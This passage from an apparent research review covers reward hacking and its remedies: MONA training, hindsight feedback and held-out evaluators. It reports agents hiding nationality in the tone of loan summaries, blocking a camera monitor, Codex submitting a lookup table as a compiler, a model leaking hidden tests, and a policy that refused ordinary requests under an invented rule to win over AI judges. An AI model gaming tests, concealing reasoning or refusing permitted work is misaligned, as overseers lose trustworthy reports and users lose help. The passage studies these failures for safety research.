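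The agent given ordinary training scored well above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. To check what the agent was relying on, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and left everything else the same, including the correct decision. The ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply. MONA's agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

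The ordinary agent appears to have signalled the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. For two otherwise identical applicants, the summaries gave the same facts but described them more doubtfully for one nationality. The agent had learned to use this tone when it made the decision in the second step. MONA does not reward the summary for helping the later decision, so training never reinforces the signal.

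The researchers first presented this as an agent learning to evade a monitor. Three months later they reported that they had accidentally run one version with the sign reversed, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality. The results were almost the same. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model so reluctant to mention nationality that a hidden signal was easier to learn than an open one. The monitor therefore probably didn't cause the concealment. The contrast between the two training methods still holds, and the reversed run suggests that a model can learn to hide its reasoning without pressure from a monitor.

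The experiment's design also favoured MONA in one respect. The later decisions were good even though nothing rewarded the agent for including useful facts in its summary. Lindner explained that the applications contain only five to ten relevant facts and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat everything. He would expect performance to drop with long applications and short summaries, unless the evaluator also rated whether the summary was informative.

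### Blocking the camera

The language model tests have only two steps each. For longer plans, the researchers used Camera Dropbox, a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The agent gets 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move, with a limit of 50 moves. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can earn more by first blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

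The approval came from a policy that always behaves as intended. Each action's approval was the reward this policy could expect if it took over after that action. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because a policy that pushes in only one box would not take advantage of a blocked camera.

The clearest figures come from training neural networks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes them from data that the DeepMind researchers released. After ordinary training, agents hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did what the designers wanted 7.7% of the time. After MONA training, they never hacked the reward and did what the designers wanted 99.9% of the time. These rates measure the trained agents' behaviour, not the share of training runs that went wrong. *MONA* reports that agents given ordinary training learned to hack in two of three runs and never discovered the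 trick in the other.

That leaves open whether MONA removed the incentive to hack or only steered the agent away from trying it. To find out, the researchers started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. This is good evidence that the incentive had changed.

### Noisy approval and longer horizons

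Perfect approval is unrealistic, since anyone who had it could simply train the agent to copy the policy behind it, so the researchers added random noise to the approval. They also varied the optimisation horizon. MONA counts one step of reward, ordinary training counts all 50, and intermediate versions count the next few steps and rely on approval for the rest. These tests used a small exact algorithm instead of a neural network.

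With perfect approval, a horizon of one step was enough for the agent to do the task. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where this took few moves, and eventually from nearly all starting positions. With noisy approval, an agent with a horizon of one step often failed at the task, and a longer horizon made up for the evaluator's mistakes.

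There was usually a range of intermediate horizons at which the agent did the task without hacking. Lindner recalled it as roughly five to 15 steps in one noisy case. Noise raised the bottom of this range, because the agent had to look further ahead to do better than a poor evaluator. It hardly moved the top, which depends on how many steps separate blocking the camera from collecting the extra reward. When the agent needed several boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. A developer with a real system would not know how long the shortest hack is, and would have to guess low.

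Removing approval made the agent less capable at short horizons, but the agent also hacked less than it did with very noisy approval. This fits the researchers' design, which relies on the short horizon for safety and on approval for competence.

Lindner told Filan that he had expected noise to do much more harm. Random noise is a mild kind of error, though, because it is no more likely to inflate the rating of a hack's first step than that of any other step. A person's mistakes follow patterns. An evaluator who is always impressed by requests for more computing power, for example, would reward the same preparation every time. Filan and Lindner agreed that nobody knows which patterns of error would break the method.

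A longer horizon does not always make an agent more capable. Suppose one path brings rewards of +1, −10 and +100, and another brings −1, +10 and −100. An agent that counts one step takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with +9, takes the second path and ends with −91. An agent that counts all three steps takes the first path again. Because of cases like this, the researchers could not prove that shortening the horizon trades performance for safety in general, although it did in their grid.

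### Learned approval in the 2026 extension

A real evaluator would have to learn what to approve of. Heath tested learned approval in Camera Dropbox by replacing the perfect approval with two simple statistical models trained on examples of agents' behaviour. One model estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended result, and the other estimated the probability that it would lead to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

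| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1 million |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1 million |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

No version with learned approval returned to heavy hacking. But the best of them did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, and in the remaining 88% or so it neither hacked nor succeeded. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so its hacking rate of zero may be weak evidence of safety.

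The short training run makes the comparison even harder to interpret. At up to 50 moves per episode, 1,536 steps could be as few as 31 episodes. The low success rate might come from poor approval or from an agent that had barely started learning, and training an agent with perfect approval for the same number of steps would help to separate the two. Most of Heath's results also come from a single run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or one that has learned to exploit the approval models. The results don't show which, but the extension provides the tools to find out.

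### Choosing the size of a step

MONA gives no protection within a step, so its protection depends heavily on how a step is defined. A step could be one reply in a conversation, one request to a website or an hour of independent work. Small steps are easier to judge, but they need more ratings and leave more of the planning to the evaluator. Larger steps let the agent find better strategies, but also more effective ways to game the reward.

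Lindner's rule is to choose the largest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For a research agent, this might mean letting it work for an hour and judging whether its approach is sound, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result. Developers would have to estimate the maximum step size by testing their evaluators and studying what the model could do in a step of a given length. The maximum would shrink as models became more capable, and the researchers concede that it could be severely constraining for strongly superhuman models.

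A hypothetical case in *MONA* shows why this choice matters. An agent trained to make money through a computer starts sending phishing emails that contain malicious code, and a scanner catches them. Ordinary training might then teach the agent to compress the code first so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, the only reward for compressing the code is an evaluator's approval, and the evaluator has no reason to prefer compressed code. This protection disappears if the agent compresses the code and sends the email within one step, because the profit then rewards both actions. In that case, only a better evaluator or a smaller step would help.

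### What short horizons cost

An agent trained with MONA will nearly always earn less observed reward than one trained to maximise that reward. This is a disadvantage if the reward is right, but it helps when the reward is wrong, as in the coding test.

The size of the loss depends on the approval. The researchers proved that if an evaluator rates each action by how well an expert would do after taking over, a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. For example, if the expert habitually plays a move that leads to 10 points but would score 12 after a different move, an agent that imitates the expert gets 10. A MONA agent picks the other move and gets at least 12. If the evaluator could foresee the results of ideal play, the agent would play ideally. But if the reward were flawed, the agent would also exploit the flaw as fully as possible, so perfect foresight is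 undesirable in that case.

The researchers' example of what MONA could lose is move 37 of the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Human players found the move so surprising that, the researchers say, an AI trained with MONA could hardly have learned it. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. Lee studied the move at length, and commentators thought it unusual but not foolish, so a top player might have rated it fairly well after seeing it. Filan thought some openings that Go programs later discovered were better examples, because people often saw their merits only after playing ten moves ahead.

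The disagreement is about how much easier it is to recognise a good idea than to have one. Lindner often sees research proposals that he considers excellent but would not have thought of, and he expects that an agent trained on good researchers' approval could do better research than they do. Filan proposed testing this directly by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Until someone runs such experiments, estimates of the loss rest on intuition.

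Approval also takes a lot of work to provide. MONA saves a little computation because it doesn't pass rewards back through time, and in some experiments it learned faster because it found good first steps sooner. Lindner thought the work of rating every step would probably outweigh these savings.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against this approach in 2020, partly because it gives the evaluator the hardest part of the job. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the evaluator can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, and training passes the credit back to the email. In myopic training, the evaluator has to decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, replied that somebody has to predict long-term effects anyway, since nobody can wait a hundred years to grade an action. Leaving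 the prediction to the agent is safe only if the agent already cares about the right results.

Ngo also pointed out that approval and reward are mathematically interchangeable. Any set of approvals would lead an ideal agent to the same behaviour as ordinary training on this reward:

reward = approval of the action − γ × (highest approval available at the next step)

For example, suppose there is no discounting, fetching a key and then opening a door each have an approval of 5, and all later actions have an approval of 0. Fetching the key earns a reward of 5 − 5 = 0, and opening the door earns 5 − 0 = 5. An ordinary agent that adds up its rewards values each action at 5, the same as the action's approval. If perfect approval and perfect reward are equivalent, Ngo saw no reason to spend more resources on approval.

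Shah accepted the equivalence but argued that it breaks down when people make mistakes, as they always do. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point, and by mistake an agent also gets 0.1 points for each step it spends in a corner. Over 50 steps the corner is worth 5 points, so an ordinary agent gives up the task. If an evaluator instead overrates stepping into the corner by 0.1, the mistake changes the agent's choice only when the right action was less than 0.1 better. Shah also expected a mistaken approval to be easy to recover from. An evaluator who carelessly approves of clicking on a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page can then approve of going back.

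This reply works if evaluators judge actions in some way other than mentally adding up a flawed score. Ngo doubted that they could, at least for agents capable of novel strategies. An evaluator who approves of whatever seems likely to gather the most berries will approve of seizing the land where berries grow, unless they notice something wrong with it. An evaluator who noticed could just as well have corrected an ordinary reward. Shah thought that people often judge actions by habits and principles without forecasting the results, and that evaluators with AI assistance could stay ahead of the agents they train. Both considered this their main disagreement, and none of the MONA experiments tests it directly.

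Ngo's argument about manipulation is the most serious objection to MONA. In Filan's version, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book that will turn into propaganda for AI. The evaluator imagines the finished book, expects to like it or expects it to sell, and approves the paragraph. The evaluator has not seen the finished book, but forecasting a reaction that would come from being fooled has the same effect as being fooled by it.

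Lindner agreed that an ideal agent could behave this way under MONA, but argued that training is unlikely to produce one. Training improves a policy through small local changes, and the first steps of a manipulation would rarely happen to look better than honest actions. Filan and Lindner concluded that the method fails when the evaluator can tell that an action will lead to a high score but not that the score will be undeserved. An evaluator who doesn't foresee the score gives no approval for preparing it, and one who foresees both the score and the trick behind it disapproves.

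Lindner thought such evaluators would be rare. Filan's counterexample was an AI that sets up something to pursue a goal by itself, such as a company or another program. The evaluator may correctly predict that the company will make a profit without knowing how, and approve of it for that reason. This could become common as more work passes to AI agents that direct other agents. Lindner called it the key problem in designing approval and had no general solution.

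Finally, Ngo argued that short-sighted training may still produce an agent that thinks ahead, because an agent that has to predict its evaluator's opinion of the future will probably learn to think about the future. Shah agreed, and *MONA* lists the related risk that an agent with goals of its own might take a step that commits its later self to pursuing them, even though training never rewarded this. Ngo added that agents would hardly ever tamper with their rewards by accident, so the real danger was intentional tampering, which myopic training does little to prevent. The grid experiments are evidence against the claim that accidental tampering is rare, since simple agents with no understanding of cameras learned to block one through trial and error. MONA stopped them, but it cannot address intentional tampering.

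### Use in large-scale training

Training a chatbot on ratings of single responses is already a standard form of short-horizon approval. Developers reinforce each response for its own rating, not for how the rest of the conversation goes. Lindner described this as more or less MONA already. The comparison shows that the approach can work commercially, but it leaves single-step hacks unsolved. For example, this kind of training did not prevent sycophancy in the GPT-4o update.

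In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA for long tasks carried out by agents. They considered it probably unnecessary for existing systems, which did little serious reward hacking that developers couldn't detect and correct. That judgement is already outdated, given the hacking rates that Prasad and colleagues measured in 2026, though MONA would help only with hacks that take more than one step to set up. The researchers made an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare violations of a safety rule and don't trust their monitor to catch them all, because ordinary training against the monitor could teach the model violations that the monitor can't detect.

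The MONA team had hoped to test the method on more realistic tasks, but when the project began, multi-step reinforcement learning on language models barely worked because agents rarely tried anything sensible enough to reinforce. By mid-2025 Lindner expected such tests to be much easier. He most wanted to see attempts to build the best possible agent for a real task, with approval designed to suit that task. By then the core team had moved on to other projects and invited others to continue the work.

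Reasoning models are an obvious candidate for this approach. Developers often reward only the final answer of a long chain of thought, so training may reinforce strange or misleading reasoning that happens to improve the answer. One proposal in the discussion of *MONA* is to show a person the reasoning so far and two possible next steps, and have them choose the better one. They would mark down a leap they couldn't follow, even if it was correct. For chains too long for anyone to read, AI debaters would argue for each step and point out, for instance, that an impressive step only rephrases something from 50,000 tokens earlier.

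## Whether the evaluator should see outcomes

With hindsight feedback, the evaluator sees an action's outcome before rating the action, while MONA withholds the outcome. MONA still allows the evaluator almost any other source of information. The agent can explain its action, and the evaluator can consult AI assistants, run a forecasting tournament or commission a research project.

Both approaches address the evaluator's ignorance of the future. Liang and colleagues argue that people are less certain about future events than about events they have experienced, and that uncertain judgements are easier to influence. They therefore want evaluators not to have to predict.

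The MONA researchers worry more about an evaluator who rates actions by their results instead of predicting them. Such an evaluator will reward any plan with good-looking results, including plans that nobody understands. In the Camera Dropbox grid, an evaluator who looked only at the final score would have reason to approve of blocking the camera, while one who had to judge that move in advance, and saw no use for it, would not.

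The two arguments often apply to different problems. A false claim about a television is a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't address, and the RLHS experiments didn't test multi-step hacks like blocking a camera. The arguments conflict when an action leads to a good result for reasons the evaluator can't follow. Hindsight feedback reinforces such an action and MONA doesn't. The action should be reinforced if it was brilliant but not if it was a trick, and the evaluator may be unable to tell which.

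### Letting a frozen model finish the loan task

*MONA* tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes, using a new version of its loan task. In the original version, a monitor rated the agent's summaries only for mentions of nationality. In the new one, which the paper calls grounded approval, a frozen model (one that training doesn't change) read each summary and accepted or rejected the application. Approval depended on whether that decision was correct. Training still reinforced each summary only for its own approval.

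Freezing the decision-maker prevents the agent from developing a private code with its later self, but multi-step hacking returned anyway. The agent quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and changing the nationality on an application affected the frozen model's decisions.

The agent didn't need a private code because the frozen model already responded to tone. In one example from the main experiment, an applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described this as a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the applicant was Welsh and an "extremely low margin" when the applicant was English. Any reader is more likely to reject the application after reading the second description.

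Suppose that neutral summaries lead to correct decisions 70% of the time and earn an average approval of 0.4, the best score possible without using nationality. If slanted summaries raise the share of correct decisions to 90%, their average approval is 0.8. Even one-step training then reinforces the slant, because the approval given at the current step already includes the later reward.

This is good evidence that a short optimisation horizon doesn't prevent multi-step hacking if the approval depends on outcomes. But it comes from a single task, with data built to make the forbidden information valuable, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise elsewhere.

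### What the loan test implies for RLHS

*MONA* uses the loan test as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail, and contrasts its approach with RLHS. The researchers think it would be safer, for future superhuman models, to use foresight and address single-step hacks such as sycophancy by other means. One option is *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided.

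RLHS hides the conversation from the world model, but the assistant can still improve the simulated outcome by influencing a simulated customer, who reads the conversation and decides what to buy. The loan test had an equivalent safeguard, because the researchers fixed the correct decision for each application before the agent wrote anything. The agent still gained by influencing the model that acted on its summary. Liang and colleagues can't remove the assistant's influence on the customer without making its advice useless.

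In a comparison across ten scenarios with 30 people each, the simulated customer's actions matched those of real people 95% of the time. This makes it less likely that the assistant was exploiting a quirk of the model, but it doesn't rule out tactics that would also work on people.

A better reply is that the two experiments measured different outcomes. The loan outcome rewarded what the developers wanted to avoid. The shopping outcome mostly measured whether the product met the customer's needs, so an assistant that steered customers towards good outcomes was usually doing its job. The dishwasher customer overpaid because partial hindsight left out the other prices, which shows what can happen when outcome information is incomplete.

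Even with a perfect simulator, hindsight feedback could reward tactics that developers don't want. If frightened customers chose more suitable refrigerators, for example, it could reward an assistant for frightening them. The evaluator in RLHS also sees the conversation and could mark the assistant down for this, unlike the automatic score in the loan test. But that helps only if the evaluator detects the tactic, and the monitor in the main loan experiment didn't detect the slanted tone.

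The assistant in the RLHS experiments also had little room for long plans, because its role ended with the purchase. The results therefore aren't evidence for or against the MONA researchers' concern about more capable agents. The MONA researchers recommend an alternative, using scalable oversight to fix single-step hacks, but they didn't test it in their own experiments.

In Filan's interview, Lindner saw some benefit in simulation. They discussed an AI that makes a chemical which leaves its overseer woozy and inclined to approve. Lindner thought an overseer who saw this in a simulation would be more sceptical than one who had already taken the chemical. A simulation can show evaluators an outcome before it changes them, which real delayed feedback can't do. Filan replied that a sceptical overseer may also reject a strange business plan that the simulator correctly predicts will succeed.

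### Six ways to build approval

*MONA* lists six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The later ones base approval more on what the agent actually achieves.

1. **The overseer's own plan.** The overseer imagines taking over after the action and approves if the action would help them finish the task. This is very restrictive, because the agent gets no credit for a step that the overseer wouldn't know how to use.
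2. **The overseer's prediction.** The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. The agent can then learn plans that the overseer recognises as good but couldn't have produced. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
3. **A better forecaster.** The overseer consults a prediction market or a research team. In the loan task, traders might notice the slant in a summary and correctly bet on a high reward, without mentioning that the reward would be undeserved.
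4. **A simulated finish by the overseer.** The overseer completes the task, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and bases approval on the result. This prevents hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but not hacks that they might complete unknowingly. The frozen model in the loan test had the overseer's role.
5. **A simulated finish by the agent.** With a perfect simulator, the agent has much the same incentives as in ordinary training. An imperfect simulator at least gives it no reason to exploit anything the simulator leaves out.
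6. **The real episode.** The overseer lets the agent finish the task in reality and calculates approval from the rewards, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The order is plausible, but most of it is untested. Heath set out to map the scale in Camera Dropbox and tested exact, noisy, deliberately wrong and learned approval, but left both kinds of simulated finish to future work.

The MONA experiments suggest that it also matters who finishes the task. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated approval from how a well-behaved policy would perform if it took over. *MONA* classes this as prediction by the overseer, but it is arguably just as close to a simulated finish. It prevented the hack because a blocked camera did not help the well-behaved policy. In the loan task, by contrast, the frozen model responded to a slanted summary, so slanting earned approval.

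RLHS is closest to a simulated finish by the overseer, because the language model that plays the customer, not the assistant, makes the purchase and gives the rating. Hiding the conversation from the world model makes RLHS somewhat safer than other versions of this design. If the assistant kept talking to the customer after the purchase, RLHS would be closer to a simulated finish by the agent, and a reply could earn credit for preparing the customer to accept a later excuse.

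Decoupled approval is harder to place on the scale, because it mainly specifies which action the supervisor rates, while the scale describes how they arrive at the rating. The agent never carries out the query action, so the supervisor must predict its outcome. This puts decoupled approval near the safe end, usually with the overseer's prediction. If developers ran the query action in a copy of the environment and rated the result, the method would count as a simulated finish.

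*MONA* describes the frozen-model method as conceptually related to decoupled approval, but the loan test rated the summary the agent had written. Rating a separately drawn summary wouldn't have solved the problem, because a slant in that summary would still have influenced the frozen model and raised the summary's own score. The proof for decoupled approval doesn't cover this case, since it excludes actions that raise only their own ratings.

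### One coding agent under each design

A made-up example, similar to MONA's coding experiment, makes the designs easier to compare. An agent writes a set of tests, which can be broad or narrow, and then a program. The evaluator gives either set a score of 1.0. The program passes 60% of the tests if they are broad and 100% if they are narrow. After release, it does what users need 60% of the time if it was written for the broad tests and 20% of the time if it was written for the narrow ones. Later rewards aren't discounted. The table shows the credit each design gives to the choice of tests.

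| Design | Broad tests | Narrow tests | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-episode reward | 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 | Narrow |
| One-step approval (MONA) | 1.0 | 1.0 | Neither |
| Decoupled approval | 1.0 | 1.0 | Neither |
| Hindsight based on test results | 0.6 | 1.0 | Narrow |
| Hindsight based on real use | 0.6 | 0.2 | Broad |

With one-step approval, any preference for broad tests has to come from the evaluator, as in MONA's experiment. An evaluator who liked short, tidy test files might favour narrow tests instead. Decoupled approval gives the same result and has an advantage only if the agent can tamper with its ratings.

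Hindsight based on test results is worse than one-step approval here. The evaluator learns that the program passed every test, but the agent chose the tests. Real use is a better guide because users choose the problems themselves.

If a developer added real use to the existing full-episode reward, the broad and narrow tests would tie. The broad tests would earn 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, and the narrow tests 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 2.2. To favour the broad tests, the developer would have to replace the test results with real use or give real use more weight.

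The results of simulated use would depend on where the simulator got its users' requests. Requests taken from the agent's tests would make the narrow program seem to work perfectly, while requests taken from the original problem description could produce results close to those of real use. Keeping the agent's tests away from the simulator serves the same purpose as hiding the conversation from the world model in RLHS.

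Results from real use can also mislead if the agent controls how they are reported. If the narrow program recorded its own failures as successes, the usage log would show a score of 1.0, and evaluation in hindsight would favour the narrow tests again.

### When outcomes help and when they don't

These cases suggest showing the evaluator outcomes when the agent can affect them, and the record of them, only through the quality of its work. Without that influence, the agent would have nothing to learn, but it shouldn't choose the tests, influence whoever finishes the task or write the log.

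The strongest counterexample is a simpler version of the loan task. Suppose a single agent reads the whole application, including the applicant's nationality, and makes the decision in one step. It can't change the correct answer or the report of the result, and there is no other model to influence. Training on outcomes would still teach it to decide by nationality, which is the better predictor in the invented data. The agent's average score could rise from 0.4 to 1.0 as it learned to do what the developers wanted to prevent. An evaluator who never saw the outcomes and only checked whether income exceeded expenses would train a fairer agent.

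Even if outcomes are accurate and independent, the evaluator therefore has to judge how the agent reached the result, unless the outcomes reflect everything the developers care about. The outcome covers most of what matters for a question such as whether a traveller has time to change planes, but not for a loan decision.

Evaluating only outcomes can also reward luck. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) points out that when an update depends only on what happens after an action, training treats two runs with the same outcome alike, whatever the agent believed when it acted. Suppose one agent recommends a medicine on good evidence that it will work, and another recommends it as a confident guess. If both patients recover, both agents get the same reward. Over many patients, outcomes would show whether the medicine works, but training on them wouldn't teach the second agent to admit when it is guessing.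 An evaluator who also reads the advice, as in RLHS, could reward an honest statement of uncertainty.

As a compromise, evaluators could study the outcomes of earlier work but rate new actions before their outcomes are known. Someone who has seen narrow tests lead to user complaints can rate such tests lower next time. Heath's learned approval, which came from models trained on past episodes, is a small version of this idea. But somebody has to identify the hacks in those episodes, and MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody can identify.

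The compromise could also bring back the problem in the loan test. If developers trained an evaluator to predict correct loan decisions from past summaries, it could learn that slanted summaries tend to lead to correct decisions. It would then approve slanted summaries of new applications without seeing their outcomes. *MONA* therefore advises against using outcome information to construct ratings for individual steps.

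## Evaluators kept out of the training loop

The remedies so far change the feedback used in training. A held-out evaluator scores the policy, but its scores are never used to train it. This doesn't prevent reward hacking but can expose it, as the gold reward model did for Gao and colleagues and hidden tests did in MONA's coding task.

The held-out evaluator can be a set of hidden tests, a second reward model, an AI judge or a group of people. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four coding models earn reward from an evaluator with loopholes, while a strict evaluator scores their programs only for auditing. A program that passes the first evaluator but fails the strict one has probably used a loophole. Because the strict evaluator's scores don't affect reward, training doesn't specifically favour programs that fool it.

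### Hidden tests for coding agents

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs, from reading a simple data format to building an operating system kernel. While they worked, the agents could run visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might need all three in one query. The written specification called for such combinations, and a reference program passed all the visible and hidden tests.

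The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the researchers organised its search for solutions. Large gaps were more common on larger jobs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although code size was only a rough predictor.

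The most extreme case was a compiler for the programming language C. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the attempt with the best visible score, so it selected the lookup program over the real compiler.

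Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. They found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, the agent wrote features that worked alone but not together, as an honest but mediocre programmer might. Weaker models had larger gaps, which also fits a lack of skill. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is stricter and counts a solution that passes visible tests but fails hidden ones as a hack only if an AI monitor finds hard-coded answers or values copied from the visible tests. According to Zhao and colleagues, *EvilGenie* (2025) found that AI judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did. Hidden tests are therefore better at showing that a visible score is too high than at showing why.

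Making the visible tests more like the hidden ones had mixed results. On the database job, adding tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points.

### A second judge, and people who read the answers

Hidden tests can't check essays or advice, so developers hold out a judge instead. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the held-out judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then used those smaller judges to train policies.

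When the training judge gave a score without reasoning first, the held-out judge worked as intended. Most policies reached the top score of 9 from their training judge, but their held-out scores eventually fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

When the training judge reasoned before scoring, the policies did very well with both that judge and the held-out judge. Liu and colleagues saw the problem only when they read the answers. One policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and praised its own refusal. It did this in all of the 100 or so answers they inspected. Rewriting the held-out judge's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help. GPT-4.1, a third judge that wasn't used in training, preferred this policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which put the policy ahead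 of Gemini 2.5 on a popular benchmark.

Agreement between two AI judges is therefore limited evidence. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to rescore answers first scored by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its training method ranked first on all four benchmarks under both judges. The gains are thus unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge. But both could still share a weakness, and GPT-4.1 is one of the judges that Liu's policy fooled.

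Reading a hundred answers was enough to expose that policy, so even a small amount of held-out human judgement can be valuable. But people may need information that the training evaluator lacked. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study couldn't tell the misleading assistant from the honest one until they saw the outcomes. Developers also have to act on what people report, and OpenAI failed to act on its expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.

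### How held-out scores leak back

Developers usually check a held-out score more than once, and they use it to decide which saved copy of the policy, or *checkpoint*, to release and whether to change the reward. Training never uses the held-out score to update the policy's weights, but the score still affects the policy through those decisions.

Part of the damage comes from luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints would each pass 70% of all possible tests, and the developer compares them on 400 hidden tests. Each measured pass rate has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 74% on average, and the developer will report an improvement that doesn't exist. A larger set of tests would shrink this error.

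A larger set won't help if the held-out evaluator has a consistent bias. Suppose it overrates confident answers, and the developer tries ten versions of the reward and keeps the one with the best held-out score. Versions that produce confident answers will tend to be chosen, even though no policy trained on the held-out evaluator. This selection favors confident answers less strongly than thousands of training updates on that evaluator would. Developers can limit the effect by using one held-out evaluator to choose between versions and saving another, with different weaknesses, for the final evaluation.

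An agent can also extract the information on its own. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. An evaluator that reports results during a task can be exploited this way even if it plays no part in training.

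### Adaptive overfitting and the reusable holdout

Statisticians had studied a similar problem before it arose with language models. A *holdout set*, which is data set aside to check a model's accuracy, gives an unbiased estimate the first time an analyst uses it. *Adaptive overfitting* occurs if the analyst uses that result to decide what to try next, because later models then depend partly on the holdout set and their measured accuracy drifts upward.

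Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to show how reusing a holdout set can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 random variables and random labels, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. They kept the variables that seemed to correlate with the labels in both the training set and the holdout set, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the 10,000 examples in the holdout set.

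The arithmetic shows why. By luck, a variable that passes the check has a correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels, in the direction the classifier will use. Adding up k such variables gives a holdout accuracy of about

Φ(0.015 × √k),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For k = 500 this is Φ(0.34), or 63%. About 5% of the variables pass, so the number of queries to the holdout set determines k. The table compares this procedure with simply picking the best of many classifiers that guess at random.

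| Variables or classifiers checked | Best single guesser | Combination of variables that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 51.4% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 63% |

Combining candidates adds up hundreds of lucky errors in the held-out score, while picking the single best scorer benefits from only one. A developer who keeps every small change that raises the held-out score is doing something closer to combining.

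Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For each query, it works as follows:

1. It computes the result on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the results were close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
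4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the noise experiment, Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04 prevented the overfitting and reported accuracy within about 0.04 of the true value. These settings were looser than the proof requires.

Under this arrangement, the number of queries matters much less than the number that reveal overfitting. According to the theorem, raising the number of queries from a thousand to a million less than doubles the holdout set needed for the same accuracy at a 5% risk of failure. Allowing 100 times as many overfitted queries requires a holdout set about ten times as large. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) states that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout set's size.

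Thresholdout suits a developer who checks occasional checkpoints. It would work poorly during training itself, because a policy that keeps exploiting its score would produce repeated overfitted queries and exhaust the budget. The guarantee also covers only error from the chance selection of examples for the holdout set, not bias shared by the raters. If the held-out raters all like flattery, Thresholdout will accurately report their high ratings for flattering answers without correcting for that preference.

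### What happened when researchers rebuilt the tests

By the late 2010s, image researchers had reused the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new versions of both by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

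Adaptive overfitting was the obvious suspect, but the pattern doesn't fit. The order of the models hardly changed, and the leads of the better models grew. On CIFAR-10, the results followed

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7.

A model that scored 95% on the old test and one that scored 90% would score about 88% and 79% on the new one, so a 5-point lead grows to about 8.5 points. The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test, as they had in a smaller replication, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They should have lost the most if their gains had come from years of tuning to the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest new images.

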